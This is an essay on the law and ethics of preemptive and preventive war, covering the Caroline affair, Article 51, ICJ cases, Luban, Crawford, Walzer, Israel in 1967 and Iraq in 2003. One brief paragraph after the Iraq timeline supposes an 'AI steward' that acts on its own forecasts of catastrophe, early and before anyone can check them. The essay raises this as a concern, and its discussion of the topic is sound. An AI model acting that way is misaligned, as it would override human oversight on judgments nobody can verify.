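# Preventive and preemptive force, and the 2003 Iraq war as a precedent

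## What separates preemptive from preventive force

A state uses preemptive force against an attack it believes is imminent. It uses preventive force against a danger that is not imminent, to stop that danger from growing or from arising at all. In both cases, the state strikes before suffering the attack it fears, and it usually claims to act in self-defence. Lawyers call any self-defence before an attack lands "anticipatory self-defence", and they dispute how early it may begin. Many of those who accept some anticipatory self-defence accept preemption but reject prevention, so their judgment of a given war depends largely on which kind of force they think it was.

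*Preemptive and Preventive War* (Barnes and Stoll, 2007) illustrates the difference with two imagined cases from the Cold War. In the first, American leaders act preemptively: they intercept and decode a Soviet order for a nuclear first strike, and launch their own strike before the Soviet missiles leave the ground. In the second, they act preventively. No such order exists, but they have concluded that the Soviet Union will attack some day and that in a few years it will be able to do far more damage than it can today, so they attack now.

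The second case has some basis in fact, since senior American officials did discuss a preventive war against the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. Barnes and Stoll list the reasons it never happened: presidents disliked the idea and feared the world's reaction, the country had too few atomic bombs, the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe, and there were other ways to contain the threat. The last reason tends to come up whenever someone proposes a preventive war, because striking early leaves many alternatives untried.

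Their definitions, which draw on the Pentagon's dictionary, are stricter than common usage. Under them, preemption requires "incontrovertible evidence" of a coming attack, and prevention requires a belief that the attack is inevitable. States have also gone to war preventively over attacks that were merely possible, and the broader definition given at the start covers those wars too.

### Five moments for using force

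It helps to put the possible moments on one scale, from latest to earliest.

1. After an attack. Enemy aircraft bomb a harbour and fly home. The victim bombs their airfield to stop the next raid.
2. While an attack is under way. Troops are crossing the border and the defenders fire on them.
3. When an attack is about to start. Enemy crews are on the point of launching missiles, and the target state hits the launchers.
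4. When the last chance to stop an attack is closing. A government has concrete intelligence that a neighbour is about to hand nuclear weapons to a terrorist group, and bombs the store while the weapons are still inside.
5. When an attack is only a future possibility. A hostile neighbour is building a reactor that could, years from now, help it make a bomb, and another state destroys the building site.

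Striking the missile launchers would be preemptive, and striking the reactor would be preventive. People disagree about the weapons store. Under what some call the last-window test, a state may strike it, because an attack could no longer be stopped once it was visible.

Writers do not agree on the labels, so the facts of a case are a better guide than a government's claim to have preempted something. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, calls the missile case "anticipatory" and keeps "pre-emptive" for cases like the weapons store. The 2002 American strategy document used "pre-emption" for force against attacks whose time and place remained uncertain. Most scholars would call such force preventive.

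Cases along the scale differ in how much the attacker has to predict. A state that strikes to stop an imminent attack must, on Deeks's account, be virtually certain who will attack, where and when, whereas a state that acts preventively needs no such certainty. Every case involves some prediction. Even the victim of the harbour raid, if it acts in self-defence and not in revenge, is predicting that the bombers will come back, though its enemy has already shown that it is willing to attack.

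Deeks adds that, regardless of timing, a strike can also be preventive if a state responds to threatening behaviour without credible evidence that the other side has both the capacity and the intent to attack. A government that has only a suspicion can therefore be acting preventively even if it believes it has waited until the last minute.

Other states respond differently to preemptive and preventive force, as two Israeli strikes show. In 1967 Israel destroyed Egypt's air force after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, and it met little criticism at the United Nations. When Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, in 1981, it met a great deal of criticism there. Deeks explains that states did not believe Iraq's programme had yet become a tangible threat.

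### The Caroline, December 1837

The classic test for imminence comes from a dispute over an American steamer, the Caroline. In late 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada, including many Americans, occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River. The Caroline, which was privately owned, began to carry men and arms to them from Schlosser, on the New York shore. Press reports of the time, reproduced by the Naval Marine Archive, say she had once been under British registration and had a conviction for smuggling. One Buffalo paper reported on 29 December that she had left that morning to work as a ferry to the island, a service that lasted one day.

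Colonel Allan McNab, who commanded the British forces nearby, planned to destroy the Caroline at Navy Island, in Canadian territory. By nightfall the ship was back at Schlosser, in the United States, with her crew and, by Kearley's count in *Raising the Caroline*, twenty-three Americans who had found no beds in town. McNab went ahead anyway. A raiding party under Commander Andrew Drew of the Royal Navy crossed the river in the dark, seized the ship, set her on fire and set her adrift.

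Later writers embellished the story of the *Caroline*, and in many versions several people die and the burning ship goes over Niagara Falls. Watt (1931), in *The case of Alexander McLeod*, found proof in the records of only one death, that of an American, Amos Durfee. The ship sank a mile or two above the falls. According to Green's *Book Review*, Craig Forcese's archival history *Destroying the Caroline* (2018) agrees that Durfee died but leaves open whether anyone else did.

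The United States protested within days and demanded redress in May 1838, but Britain did not answer. In November 1840, the state of New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, and charged him with murder and arson for his supposed part in the raid. Watt points out that McLeod had been five or six miles away. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, told his minister in Washington, Henry Fox, to leave the country if New York executed McLeod. Britain now acknowledged the raid as an official act for which it alone was responsible.

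Daniel Webster, the new secretary of state, accepted that this meant McLeod could not be tried for murder. But he maintained the American complaint against Britain in his letter to Fox of 24 April 1841, which contains the sentence that people still quote.

### Webster's formula

The sentence puts the burden of proof on the British government, which had to "show" that it acted from "a necessity of self-defence" and not merely for advantage. The necessity had to be "instant", meaning pressing at that moment, and "overwhelming", which one may read as strong enough to override another country's right to its own soil. It also had to leave "no choice of means", so that nothing milder than force would have worked, and "no moment for deliberation", so that there was no time to think or to take the matter up with Washington.

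Webster applied these phrases to the facts of the raid. As Kearley quotes the letter, Britain would have to prove that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight or tried to tell the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing and holding the vessel would not have been enough. Webster added that his government could not believe any such necessity had existed.

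The less famous second half of the formula limits what a state may do once it has begun to use force. Even if the British had been entitled to cross the river, they had to show that they did "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Webster wrote that an act justified by necessity "must be limited by that necessity, and kept clearly within it".

Webster's letter is an odd founding text for the law of striking first, because he wrote it more than three years after the event, as one party to a dispute, to show that a particular strike had been wrong. He set a high standard because he was defending his own country's territory. American officials could be more relaxed about entering foreign territory. Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020) pairs Webster's letter with an American statement about crossing the Mexican frontier, under which a temporary occupation needed "no justification but the necessity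 which led to it".

Webster was also writing about a narrow subject, one peacetime raid on a private ship in the territory of a state that, as he saw it, had done Britain no wrong. In his day a government needed no legal excuse for going to war, so a plea of self-defence mattered mainly for uses of force short of war. Kearley found that for about a century the writers of later treatises kept the case in that setting, under headings such as neutrality or intervention. In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings called the case the "locus classicus" (standard authority) of the law of self-defence. The war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited Webster's test after the Second World War. By 1963 two British authors, Humphrey Waldock and Rosalyn Higgins, were applying his words to every kind of self-defence.

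Kearley thinks this was a mistake, and the objection is hard to answer on one point. Taken literally as a general rule, the formula would require a country under invasion to look for alternatives to force before fighting back. Kearley would apply the test only to force used outside a state's own borders, including anticipatory self-defence, where its strictness makes sense.

Another difficulty is that the Caroline incident may not have been a case of anticipation. Navy Island was Canadian soil, so the rebels had already invaded, and they had been shelling the Canadian shore and boats on the river. Forcese argues that the raid answered an attack in progress. Green's review finds this largely persuasive but notes that the ship was tied up for the night, between supply runs. On the scale above, the incident is closer to the troops crossing the border than to the missiles on their launchers.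 Even so, lawyers on both sides of the argument over preemption now invoke the formula that came from it.

### The UN Charter

Since 1945, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter has barred members from "the threat or use of force" against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". A government that wants to use force on its own decision therefore needs an exception, and the one the Charter names is self-defence. Under Article 51, states keep their "inherent right" to defend themselves, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has acted to maintain peace. The Council has wider powers and may order force against a mere threat to the peace.

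The answer then depends on how one reads the words "if an armed attack occurs". On the narrow reading, the right to self-defence begins only once an attack has occurred, and a state that fears one must go to the Security Council. The jurists Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup took this view, though Brownlie allowed that a state might sometimes use force against an offensive operation before it had become an attack. Sabouri, writing for a Belgian defence institute, applies the narrow reading to the 2003 Iraq war and concludes that the Charter did not permit the invasion.

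The wide reading is based on the word "inherent". On this reading, the Charter preserved a right that states already had, which included using force against an imminent attack, as in Webster's formula. A panel that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004 took this view, provided that the state uses proportionate force and has no other way to stop the attack.

Deeks judges that the narrow reading is now a minority view, as is the opposite view that a state may lawfully use preventive force on its own authority. Most of the debate concerns positions between these two, where it is unclear how strictly to read Webster. Deeks cites Michael Doyle, a scholar of international relations, who found almost no use of force in history that met all of Webster's conditions.

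The International Court of Justice counts only the gravest uses of force as "armed attacks", so a minor border shooting may breach Article 2(4) without giving the victim a right to self-defence under Article 51.

### Necessity, proportionality and last resort

Two further requirements come from custom, the law formed by what states do and accept as binding. Both originate in Webster's letter and apply to every act of self-defence, whatever its timing. In *The Ratione Temporis Elements of Self-Defence*, Green explains how lawyers now understand them.

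Necessity means that no peaceful or less harmful means would stop the threat. A state must be able to show that it had no practical or reasonable alternative, but it need not have tried any alternatives first. Failed negotiations can serve as evidence, though the law does not require them. Necessity is often described as a requirement that force be a last resort, which can wrongly suggest that a state must try every alternative before using force.

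Proportionality means that defensive force must not exceed what is needed to stop the threat. Green calls it a common misconception that the force must match the attack, such as ten missiles for ten missiles. If driving off a small raid takes a large force, a large force is proportionate, but the justification ends once the raid is over.

Necessity and proportionality are harder to judge the earlier a state acts, and requiring an attack to be imminent is partly a rough way of ensuring that both can be judged. Diplomacy clearly has nothing left to offer two minutes before a launch, but five years before a state might have a bomb, there are still inspections, sanctions, threats and bargains to try, and its government may change in the meantime. Proportionality is also hard to judge that early because nobody can say how much force it would take to stop an attack with no known date, size or plan.

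### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

People now test these ideas against the American-led invasion of Iraq. The feared threat was weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

- 1991: A coalition under American leadership drives Iraq out of Kuwait, and the Security Council orders Iraq to give up its WMD under inspection.
- 1998: Iraq stops cooperating, the inspectors leave, and the United States and Britain bomb Iraqi sites for four days.
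- June to September 2002: President George W. Bush argues for striking before threats mature, and a new National Security Strategy makes this official policy.
- November 2002: The Security Council gives Iraq a final opportunity to comply, and inspectors return.
- March 2003: The United States and its allies invade, and the search that follows finds no stockpiles of the weapons.

Barnes and Stoll note that the administration used its new doctrine, which they call one of preventive war, as one of several justifications for the invasion. The moral verdict on the war depends both on whether the weapons existed and, separately, on whether the evidence for them looked credible at the time.

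The same questions arise for an AI steward, a hypothetical, very capable AI system that people have entrusted with protecting humanity from catastrophe and that can act on its own assessment. Timing matters because a system that predicts dangers years ahead would be prone to act equally early, when milder remedies remain and nobody can yet check whether the danger is real.

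## The case for waiting until an attack is imminent

The strict view of striking first has two versions. The stronger is the narrow reading of Article 51, under which a state may not strike first on its own decision. The milder version allows preemption but not prevention, so the two differ only on whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent.

The stronger version of this case comes mainly from lawyers. They argue that if each government could stretch the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter to cover attacks it expects, the Charter's ban on force would forbid very little. A review of an essay collection, *Preemption* (2010), explains that even lawyers who accept some anticipatory self-defence have kept it narrow for fear that it would be read too permissively.

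### What the Court has decided and left open

In the 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua, and mined Nicaraguan ports. It called this collective self-defence, arguing that Nicaragua was supporting rebels in El Salvador. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1986. It held that a state's right of self-defence is "subject to the State concerned having been the victim of an armed attack", and that giving rebels weapons or supplies does not amount to such an attack.

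That sentence, which strict readers like to quote, does not settle whether a state may respond to an imminent attack. One paragraph earlier, the judges had noted that both sides were arguing about attacks that had already occurred. Nobody had raised the question of imminent attacks, and the Court wrote that it "expresses no view on that issue".

Two less famous passages of the judgment support the strict side more strongly. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The Court answered that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted a limit. Iraq's position in 2003 was different, because the Security Council had ordered it to disarm. The other passage concerns how customary law changes. The Court reasoned that when a state breaks a rule but claims an exception within it, the state confirms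 the rule. A government that bombs early and insists that an attack was imminent therefore does little to make preventive force lawful.

The question came before the International Court of Justice again in the *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Ugandan troops had been pursuing rebels in eastern Congo with the Congolese government's consent, which ended by August 1998 at the latest. That September the Ugandan high command decided to keep its forces there and listed five security interests, such as denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory and guarding against "irresponsible threats of invasion". The Court called these interests "essentially preventative" and noted that only one of the five referred to anything that had already happened. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* describes the aims as "not consonant with the concept of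 self-defence".

In court, however, Uganda argued that it had been responding to past attacks. Its lawyers presumably thought that an openly preventive case would lose. Because of that choice, the Court again did not say whether a state may use force to preempt an imminent attack. It ruled against Uganda because a rebel group had carried out the attacks and Uganda could not show that the Congolese government was behind them. Neither this ruling nor the earlier one supported preventive force.

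Many governments have defended the narrow text. Around 1970, while a UN committee was trying to define aggression, thirteen states proposed wording that would allow self-defence only after an armed attack had occurred, according to the United Nations' *Article 51*, a survey of practice under that article. The Non-Aligned Movement (2024), a grouping of about 120 mostly developing states, has repeatedly rejected wider readings of the right. At its 2024 summit, it restated its general opposition to attempts by some states to "unilaterally reinterpret, redefine, redraft or apply selectively" the treaties that bind them. Customary law depends on what states accept, so opposition from so many makes it hard to claim that the right has grown. But states risk little by signing a summit declaration, and a member that expected an attack next week might take a different view.

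### Luban's argument about rules

The legal materials show what the rule may be. In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban considers why anyone should want it. He judges a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. The usual argument for a preventive war is that it protects something worth protecting and that fighting now is better than fighting later. Luban accepts that both claims may be true of a particular war, but he objects to a general permission for wars of that kind.

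A rule that permits one state to wage preventive war permits every state to do so. Luban notes that even Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 against making prevention a principle available to every nation. Such a principle would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other, and Luban adds North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, and Israel and Syria. During the Cold War, it would have justified a first strike by whichever superpower saw a favourable moment.

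A rule permitting preventive war would also apply in the situations where people judge worst. Reasonable people disagree about distant dangers, and fear usually keeps people from thinking rationally about them. The leaders of the threatening state may not know themselves what they will want in five years. The evidence would consist of arms programmes, alliances and troop deployments, which governments decide on all the time, so war would become a routine part of politics.

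Luban's third point is that the permission itself makes rivals dangerous to each other. He takes the idea from Thomas Schelling, who studied the fear of surprise attack between nuclear powers. Shue (2005) explains it at length in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*. Suppose states A and B are rivals that dislike each other, but each would rather be left alone than fight.

1. At first both live under a rule against striking first, which most states obey. A thinks B will probably not attack, so A waits. Because A is waiting, B can safely wait too.
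2. The rule changes, and a state may now attack a rival that could become a threat. Neither A nor B has bought a missile or moved a soldier.
3. A must now reckon that B may attack on the strength of B's own forecast of what A will do. A cannot see that forecast, so it does not know how to stay on the right side of it.
4. B reasons about A in the same way.
5. A realises that B is afraid, and that fear gives B a reason to strike. B has become more dangerous, which under the new rule is a ground for A to strike. B can follow this reasoning as well as A can.
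6. One of them attacks and sincerely pleads self-defence.

Suppose A would lose 100 if B struck first and 40 if A struck first, since even a successful war is destructive. If A waits and B does nothing, A loses nothing. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 100 times the probability that B attacks, so A does better to wait as long as that probability is below 40 per cent. Under the old rule, A might put it at 5 per cent, so its expected loss would be 5 if it waited, compared with a certain loss of 40 if it struck. If B becomes frightened, that is enough to raise A's estimate above 40 per cent, even if B is no more hostile than before.

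The spiral would not start if B could retaliate so heavily that A would lose 95 by striking first, because A would then gain from striking only if it were almost certain that B would attack. A rule that allows force only against imminent attacks works by keeping each state's estimate of the chance of attack low, since a state can avoid being attacked by not preparing an attack of its own.

All this assumes that governments take the rule into account. Betts, in *Striking First* (2003), knows of no case in which international law blocked a decision to go to war, and thinks that legal conclusions mostly serve to justify decisions made on other grounds. Luban replies that states break every norm about war, and that the proper test is what would happen if they mostly obeyed this one. That is a fair way to choose a moral rule, but it does not show that A's fear of B depends on what the rule permits.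 Shue claims more modestly that the rule gives leaders one reason among others not to attack, and lets them expect the same of their rivals. Public announcements, at least, probably do affect expectations, and a state whose strongest enemy has published a strategy of attacking first has good grounds to expect an attack.

Luban adds that governments acting in bad faith could inflate a threat, and he thinks American leaders did so over Iraq. He gives this objection less weight because his others also apply to honest governments.

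### The exception for rogue states

Luban accepts some preventive wars. Supporters of prevention often cite the 1930s, when Britain and France might have averted a world war by attacking Germany before it had rearmed. Luban thinks they have a point, but that it depends on the peculiar character of Hitler's regime, which preached aggression, practised violence at home and built up its army openly. He therefore allows preventive war against a "rogue state", which he identifies by its militarism, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on that ideology and a growing capacity to threaten others. He calls an attack by such a state imminent because it is highly probable, even if it is not close in time.

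Only the likely victim may use this exception. Luban thought Saddam Hussein's Iraq a clear example of a rogue state, but he expected it to use new weapons against Iran or perhaps Israel. So the exception would not have covered an American or British invasion even if Iraq had been building a nuclear weapon. Shue describes Luban as largely defending the Bush administration's policy, which seems unfair given that restriction.

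Luban tries hard to keep the exception small, but his calculation shows why that is difficult. If the chance of an attack in any one year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one attack within *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 10 per cent, this passes 80 per cent after a little more than fifteen years. Anyone who treats an 80 per cent chance as "imminent" could then justify war against a rival that will most likely not attack this year or next.

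Luban would forbid states from adding up the chance of attack over many years. A yearly chance of 10 per cent suggests an enemy with no present intention to attack, and the cumulative chance grows only because circumstances might change. He requires facts about the enemy's history, policy and intentions. Confirmed evidence that Saddam was seeking a nuclear weapon and meant to give it to terrorists would have been enough, but not a worry that some successor might do so one day. Luban also excludes threats to a country's prosperity. Japan depended on imported raw materials that the American navy could cut off, so a rule that covered economic threats would have justified the attack on Pearl Harbor.

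Terrorism makes the exception even harder to limit. Luban extends it to states that are likely to pass WMD to terrorists, but he hesitates to include states that merely tolerate terrorists or fail to suppress them. He observes that if those states counted, the United States could have invaded Russia over its black market in uranium, or Pakistan and Saudi Arabia over popular support for al-Qaeda.

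Shue objects that American policy counted as a rogue state whatever government the administration called one at the time. Threatening a government that is already determined to attack does little to start a spiral, because its plans do not depend on what its target does, though Shue warns that the threat could drive it to do something desperate. But Shue knew of no government then in power that was firmly committed to attacking the United States, and any government that suspects it is considered a rogue state gains a new reason to strike. Vagueness can help a state that wants to deter, since rivals who are unsure what would provoke it may act more cautiously, but a vague threat of preventive war creates enemies.

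Shue gives an example from September 2003, when no weapons had turned up in Iraq. John Bolton, an American under-secretary of state, said that whether Iraq had possessed them "isn't really the issue", and pointed to the weapons scientists Saddam had kept on. Shue guesses that half the world's governments employ scientists who could build a nuclear weapon.

Luban can write the exception narrowly, but governments probably wouldn't keep it narrow. The state that feels threatened would be the one judging whether its neighbour is militaristic or has a violent ideology. In several of the rival pairs Luban lists, each side could conclude that the other meets most of his criteria. The exception is therefore open to the objection he raised against the general permission, that it relies on unreliable judgment.

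### How preemption slides into prevention

Neta Crawford, a political scientist, argues in *The Slippery Slope to Preventive War* (2003) that a rule allowing only preemption can decay even if nobody deliberately changes it, as somebody did in the example of A and B. She accepts preemption on four conditions. The state must define the "self" it defends narrowly, as the life and health of its people. There must be strong evidence that war is inevitable and likely within days or weeks, including evidence of both capability and intention. The strike must be likely to remove or greatly reduce the threat. And there must be no time for other measures to work.

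Fear and ambition lead states to loosen these conditions. Crawford cites a September 2001 Pentagon review that listed "access to key markets and strategic resources" among the enduring national interests of the United States. A state that counts protecting such interests as self-defense, and strikes first to do so, will be hard to distinguish from an aggressor.

The demand for evidence also weakens. After a surprise attack, a government may come to see small threats as large ones. Because it knows that terrorists hide their preparations, a lack of evidence no longer reassures it. Eventually it asks only whether an enemy has, or might some day have, the means to do harm. Using force on that basis is prevention, even if the government still calls it "preemption".

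A frightened government may take a rival's secrecy as proof of bad intentions, but Crawford points out that the rival may be hiding a force meant only for deterrence, especially if it fears a preventive strike. A policy of striking early thus gives other states a reason to act in ways that look suspicious.

To judge intent, Crawford would ask whether the enemy has threatened to do harm soon or has recently done harm, and whether it is now moving forces into position to do significant harm. She concludes that if the United States had received clear warning of the attacks of 11 September 2001, it would have been justified in arresting the hijackers, but not in going to war in Afghanistan beforehand to destroy al-Qaeda's camps. Many people will find this too strict, because al-Qaeda had already bombed two American embassies in 1998. Those bombings arguably satisfy her first question, so her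 conclusion must depend on the second.

### What imminence is for

One argument for waiting until an attack is imminent is that waiting can provide evidence of intent. Many states could attack a neighbour but never will. Intentions are hidden, but a state that is about to attack usually has to do something visible, such as moving troops or fuelling missiles. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, quoted in *Doctrine or Doctrinaire* (Eckert and Mofidi, 2004), likewise allowed a nation to anticipate an enemy's plans but not to attack "upon vague and uncertain suspicions".

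Visible preparations can still mislead. Shue recalls that in October 1973 Kissinger raised the alert level of American nuclear forces to warn the Soviet Union to stay out of a conflict. Soviet leaders might have mistaken the signal for preparation for an attack. If a government can misjudge preparations it can see, Shue argues, it is far more likely to misjudge a threat that has not yet developed.

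Waiting also leaves time for relations to improve or diplomacy to succeed. Crawford quotes Otto von Bismarck, who told his emperor in 1875 that he would never advise war merely because an opponent seemed likely to begin one soon, since nobody can foresee events well enough. Eckert and Mofidi set a legal condition that a state may plead preemptive self-defence only if the threat is too close for it to go through the United Nations.

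Finally, outsiders can check a claim that an attack is imminent. Massed troops can be photographed, and a government can later show intercepted orders to a court. Luban observes that once a preventive war has begun, nobody can find out whether the forecast behind it was right, because the war has changed what would have happened. In the Congo case, the judges examined Uganda's claim that Congo, Sudan and the rebels were conspiring against it and found the evidence too weak to rely on. They also noted that Uganda had not reported any need for self-defence to the Security Council at the time. The Court had said in 1986 that such silence may indicate that a state did not believe its own claim of self-defence.

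Dipert (2006) disagrees with the strict view and argues that a few rare preventive wars could be moral, but he too thinks that the hard cases depend on what an attacker can know. If a government could know its enemy's distant plans as surely as a general knows that tanks are at the border, it would no longer need imminence as evidence of intent. But it would still have years to try alternatives to war, and outsiders would still have to trust its claims about what it knew.

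### The first blow

The main objection to waiting until an attack is imminent is that no law can require a state to absorb a first strike that might destroy it. Samuel Pufendorf wrote in the seventeenth century, long before nuclear weapons, that defence does not require one to "receive the first blow".

The objection is strongest against the narrow reading of Article 51, under which, on its face, a state must wait until the missiles have been launched. The milder reading allows the state to strike the launchers first. Shue, who accepts preemption in rare cases, adds a condition that reduces the problem. A state may preempt only if the evidence of an attack is compelling and the enemy's first strike would probably leave it unable to resist, which most first strikes in history have not done. If its defence would probably succeed whether or not it struck first, it should wait, because it may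 be wrong about the attack.

The strict theorist can also say that the objection counts the danger of waiting and suffering an attack the state could have stopped, but ignores the danger of striking by mistake and starting a war that would never have happened. Everyone who dies in such a war dies because of that mistake. A state that claims the right to strike first to avoid an attack must also grant that right to its rivals, which makes a first strike more likely. In the example above, A faced a 5 per cent risk of attack under the old rule, but it was safer than it would be if both sides were calculating whether to strike first.

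Crawford acknowledges that her position requires states to "accept some vulnerability and uncertainty". She would reduce both by other means, such as better intelligence, physical protection, arms control and negotiation. She also grants that the standard of evidence must not be so high that nobody can stop an attacker in time.

These replies are strongest against states with armies, whose preparations take time and are hard to hide. They are weaker against a small group with a nuclear or biological weapon, where Crawford concedes there may be little or no warning. Shue goes further and concedes that some terrorists, whom he calls "predatory", will attack whatever their target does. Striking them first therefore cannot provoke them into a war they did not want, provided that the strikes hit nobody else. Strict theorists may answer that such dangers are rare and that fear makes them look common,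 as it did with Iraq. But that answer does not help a government that really does face a hidden weapon, because it may no longer have a target to strike by the time the attack is visibly imminent.

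## Walzer's middle position and its critics

The American political theorist Michael Walzer would let a state strike before an attack is imminent, but not merely because a rival might one day become dangerous. In the spring of 1967 he was touring the United States to speak against the Vietnam War when Israel attacked Egypt, and he defended the Israeli attack just as fervently. He recalled in an interview with Haaretz (2026) that some people found this inconsistent. He wrote *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which has a chapter on anticipating attacks, to explain why some wars are just and others are not.

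In that chapter he revises what he calls the "legalist paradigm", which compares states to the citizens of a country. Under it, a state may go to war only over a wrong it has suffered or is minutes away from suffering. Walzer keeps this as his baseline, but he thinks it is stricter than people's judgments about real wars, and he treats those judgments as his evidence.

### Why Webster's test is too strict

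In Walzer's view, Webster's formula permits little more than a reflex, like throwing up one's arms as a blow arrives. Hardly anyone would deny a victim that much, so the formula settles very little. It also fits badly with the experience of governments before a war, which often have days or weeks to deliberate, unsure whether they can avoid war and whether to strike first. Taken literally, "no moment for deliberation" would count against a government that used this time to think.

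Walzer also departs from Webster because of his view of what makes aggression wrong. As Walzer later restated it, the aggressor wrongs people by forcing them to fight and die for the state that protects their common life. Crossing a border matters because of the threat it signals. If so, a state can commit much of the wrong before its soldiers cross.

### Wars for the balance of power

Walzer puts wars to preserve a balance of power at the opposite end of the scale from Webster. From the seventeenth century on, many European statesmen believed that no state should grow strong enough to dominate the rest, and that the others should fight to prevent it. Francis Bacon wanted rulers to watch like sentinels for growth in their neighbours' power, including gains in trade as well as territory.

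Walzer reduces the case for preventive wars to two claims. The first is that the balance of power protects the liberty of Europe, so it is worth defending even at some sacrifice. The second is that a war fought before the balance tips requires less sacrifice than a later one at worse odds. One could reply, much as Luban does, that power shifts all the time and that states that accept both claims will fight endlessly. Walzer finds this reply plausible but does not rely on it, because he doubts that anyone could make the calculation, which would require knowing how wars that nobody fought would have turned out.

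Walzer objects to attacking a neighbour merely because its power is growing, since that growth is not evidence of what it intends. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had rejected such attacks in 1625. *Preemptive or Preventive War* (Barela, 2004) quotes him as saying that they may be expedient but cannot be just.

Walzer tests the argument on the War of the Spanish Succession. When the king of Spain, the last of his line, died in 1700, the throne went to the Duke of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Louis had a long record of expansion, and he refused to rule out that Anjou might inherit France as well. An alliance led by Britain went to war to stop Louis from dominating Europe.

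Vattel built a general rule on this case. When a state with a record of rapacity and ambition is about to gain formidable power, others may demand guarantees from it and attack if it refuses. But he admitted that, in hindsight, the allies had been too suspicious. Walzer thinks the rule should change to reflect that. Spain had chosen Anjou for Spanish reasons, so the choice revealed nothing about French plans, and Louis's refusal to make promises showed at most what he hoped for. Britain could have formed a closer alliance with Austria and watched what Louis did next. Louis had about as bad a record as a king could have, so Walzer's verdict on 1700 makes it hard to justify a later war by pointing to a ruler's past aggression and growing strength.

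### Three conditions for a sufficient threat

Walzer draws his line at what he calls a "sufficient threat". Walzer sets three conditions for it:

1. The other state shows a manifest intent to injure. Vattel had looked for earlier signs of ambition, whereas Walzer requires current and particular ones.
2. It is preparing actively enough to make that intent a positive danger. A general increase in its power does not count.
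3. Waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly magnify the risk.

In Walzer's view, boasts and insults do not amount to a threat, and neither does an ordinary arms race, unless one side breaks a limit that both had accepted. Even minor violence may show that a state wants to keep a quarrel small. Alliances, troop movements and blockades may count as threats, depending on the circumstances. Walzer declines to say how many days or weeks ahead a state may act. His general rule is that it may fight when failing to do so would "seriously risk" its territory or independence, and he concedes that the word "seriously" leaves a great deal to judgment.

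The third condition resembles the last-window test, but Walzer does not require the attack to be almost certain, or even probable in the near future, and his main example depends on that difference.

### Israel's first strike in June 1967

The crisis began in mid-May 1967, when Soviet officials spread reports that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. United Nations observers quickly confirmed the reports were false. Egypt nevertheless put its forces on maximum alert on 14 May and began to build them up in the Sinai. Four days later it expelled the UN force stationed there, and on 22 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, a step Israel had long said it would treat as a cause for war. On 29 May Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Jordan put its army under Egyptian command in the event of war, and Iraq joined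 the alliance several days later. Israel attacked on 5 June.

Walzer's second condition, active preparation, is the easiest to apply, since Egypt had moved an army to the border and imposed a blockade. The first is much harder, because Walzer himself thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war. Israel later published captured plans for an invasion of the Negev desert, but he thinks they were probably for a counter-attack or a later date, and that Nasser would have been delighted to keep the straits closed and his army in place without fighting. Menachem Begin, who had sat in the Israeli cabinet that decided on the attack, also said in a 1982 speech as prime minister that the Egyptian troops in the Sinai did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

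Walzer finds the intent to injure in Nasser's aim of endangering Israel, which Nasser stated often, and in military moves that served "no other, more limited goal". The claim about the military moves is hard to reconcile with Walzer's own account, in which Nasser would have considered a blockade without war a great victory. A strict theorist could say that Egypt was coercing Israel, and that coercion calls for a response short of war.

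Whether waiting greatly magnified the risk depended on how the two armies were organised. Egypt had a large army of long-term regulars, which it could leave on the border indefinitely. Israel could match it only by calling up reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long. Israeli leaders first looked for a political settlement, but the Western powers would not put pressure on Egypt. Walzer argues that if Israel had sent its reservists home, it would have been open to attack at any time. He accepts that the same deployment would not put the same time pressure on a country with a different kind of army. So the right to strike first depends partly on how the threatened state has arranged its defences.

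Israelis were also very frightened. They emptied the food shops and dug thousands of graves in the military cemeteries. Walzer says that fear alone gives no right to attack, but he thinks this fear was "just" because the danger was real and Nasser had created it on purpose.

In a later talk, published in *Arguing About War* (2004), Walzer called 1967 the classic case of preemption, in which the enemy's attack is "literally on its way". His earlier book makes a different argument. Even those who allow only preemption can accept the Israeli strike if an Egyptian attack was on its way, but if it was not, the case supports a much wider permission to strike first. Israel still acted preemptively if its leaders believed that an attack was imminent, but the earlier book's argument does not depend on that belief.

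Other governments can also use a wider permission. In *Casuistries of Peace and War* (London Review of Books, 2003), the historian Perry Anderson imagined how the Bush administration might answer its critics. One answer was that Walzer had defended the most admired preemptive strike of the post-war era, and that the United States could claim the same right in Iraq.

### Walzer on Iraq

In *No Strikes*, published in The New Republic in September 2002, Walzer called the proposed Iraq war preventive rather than preemptive, because nobody expected an Iraqi attack "tomorrow or next Tuesday". He assumed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build nuclear ones, and might use any of them. His verdict therefore did not depend on the later failure to find such weapons.

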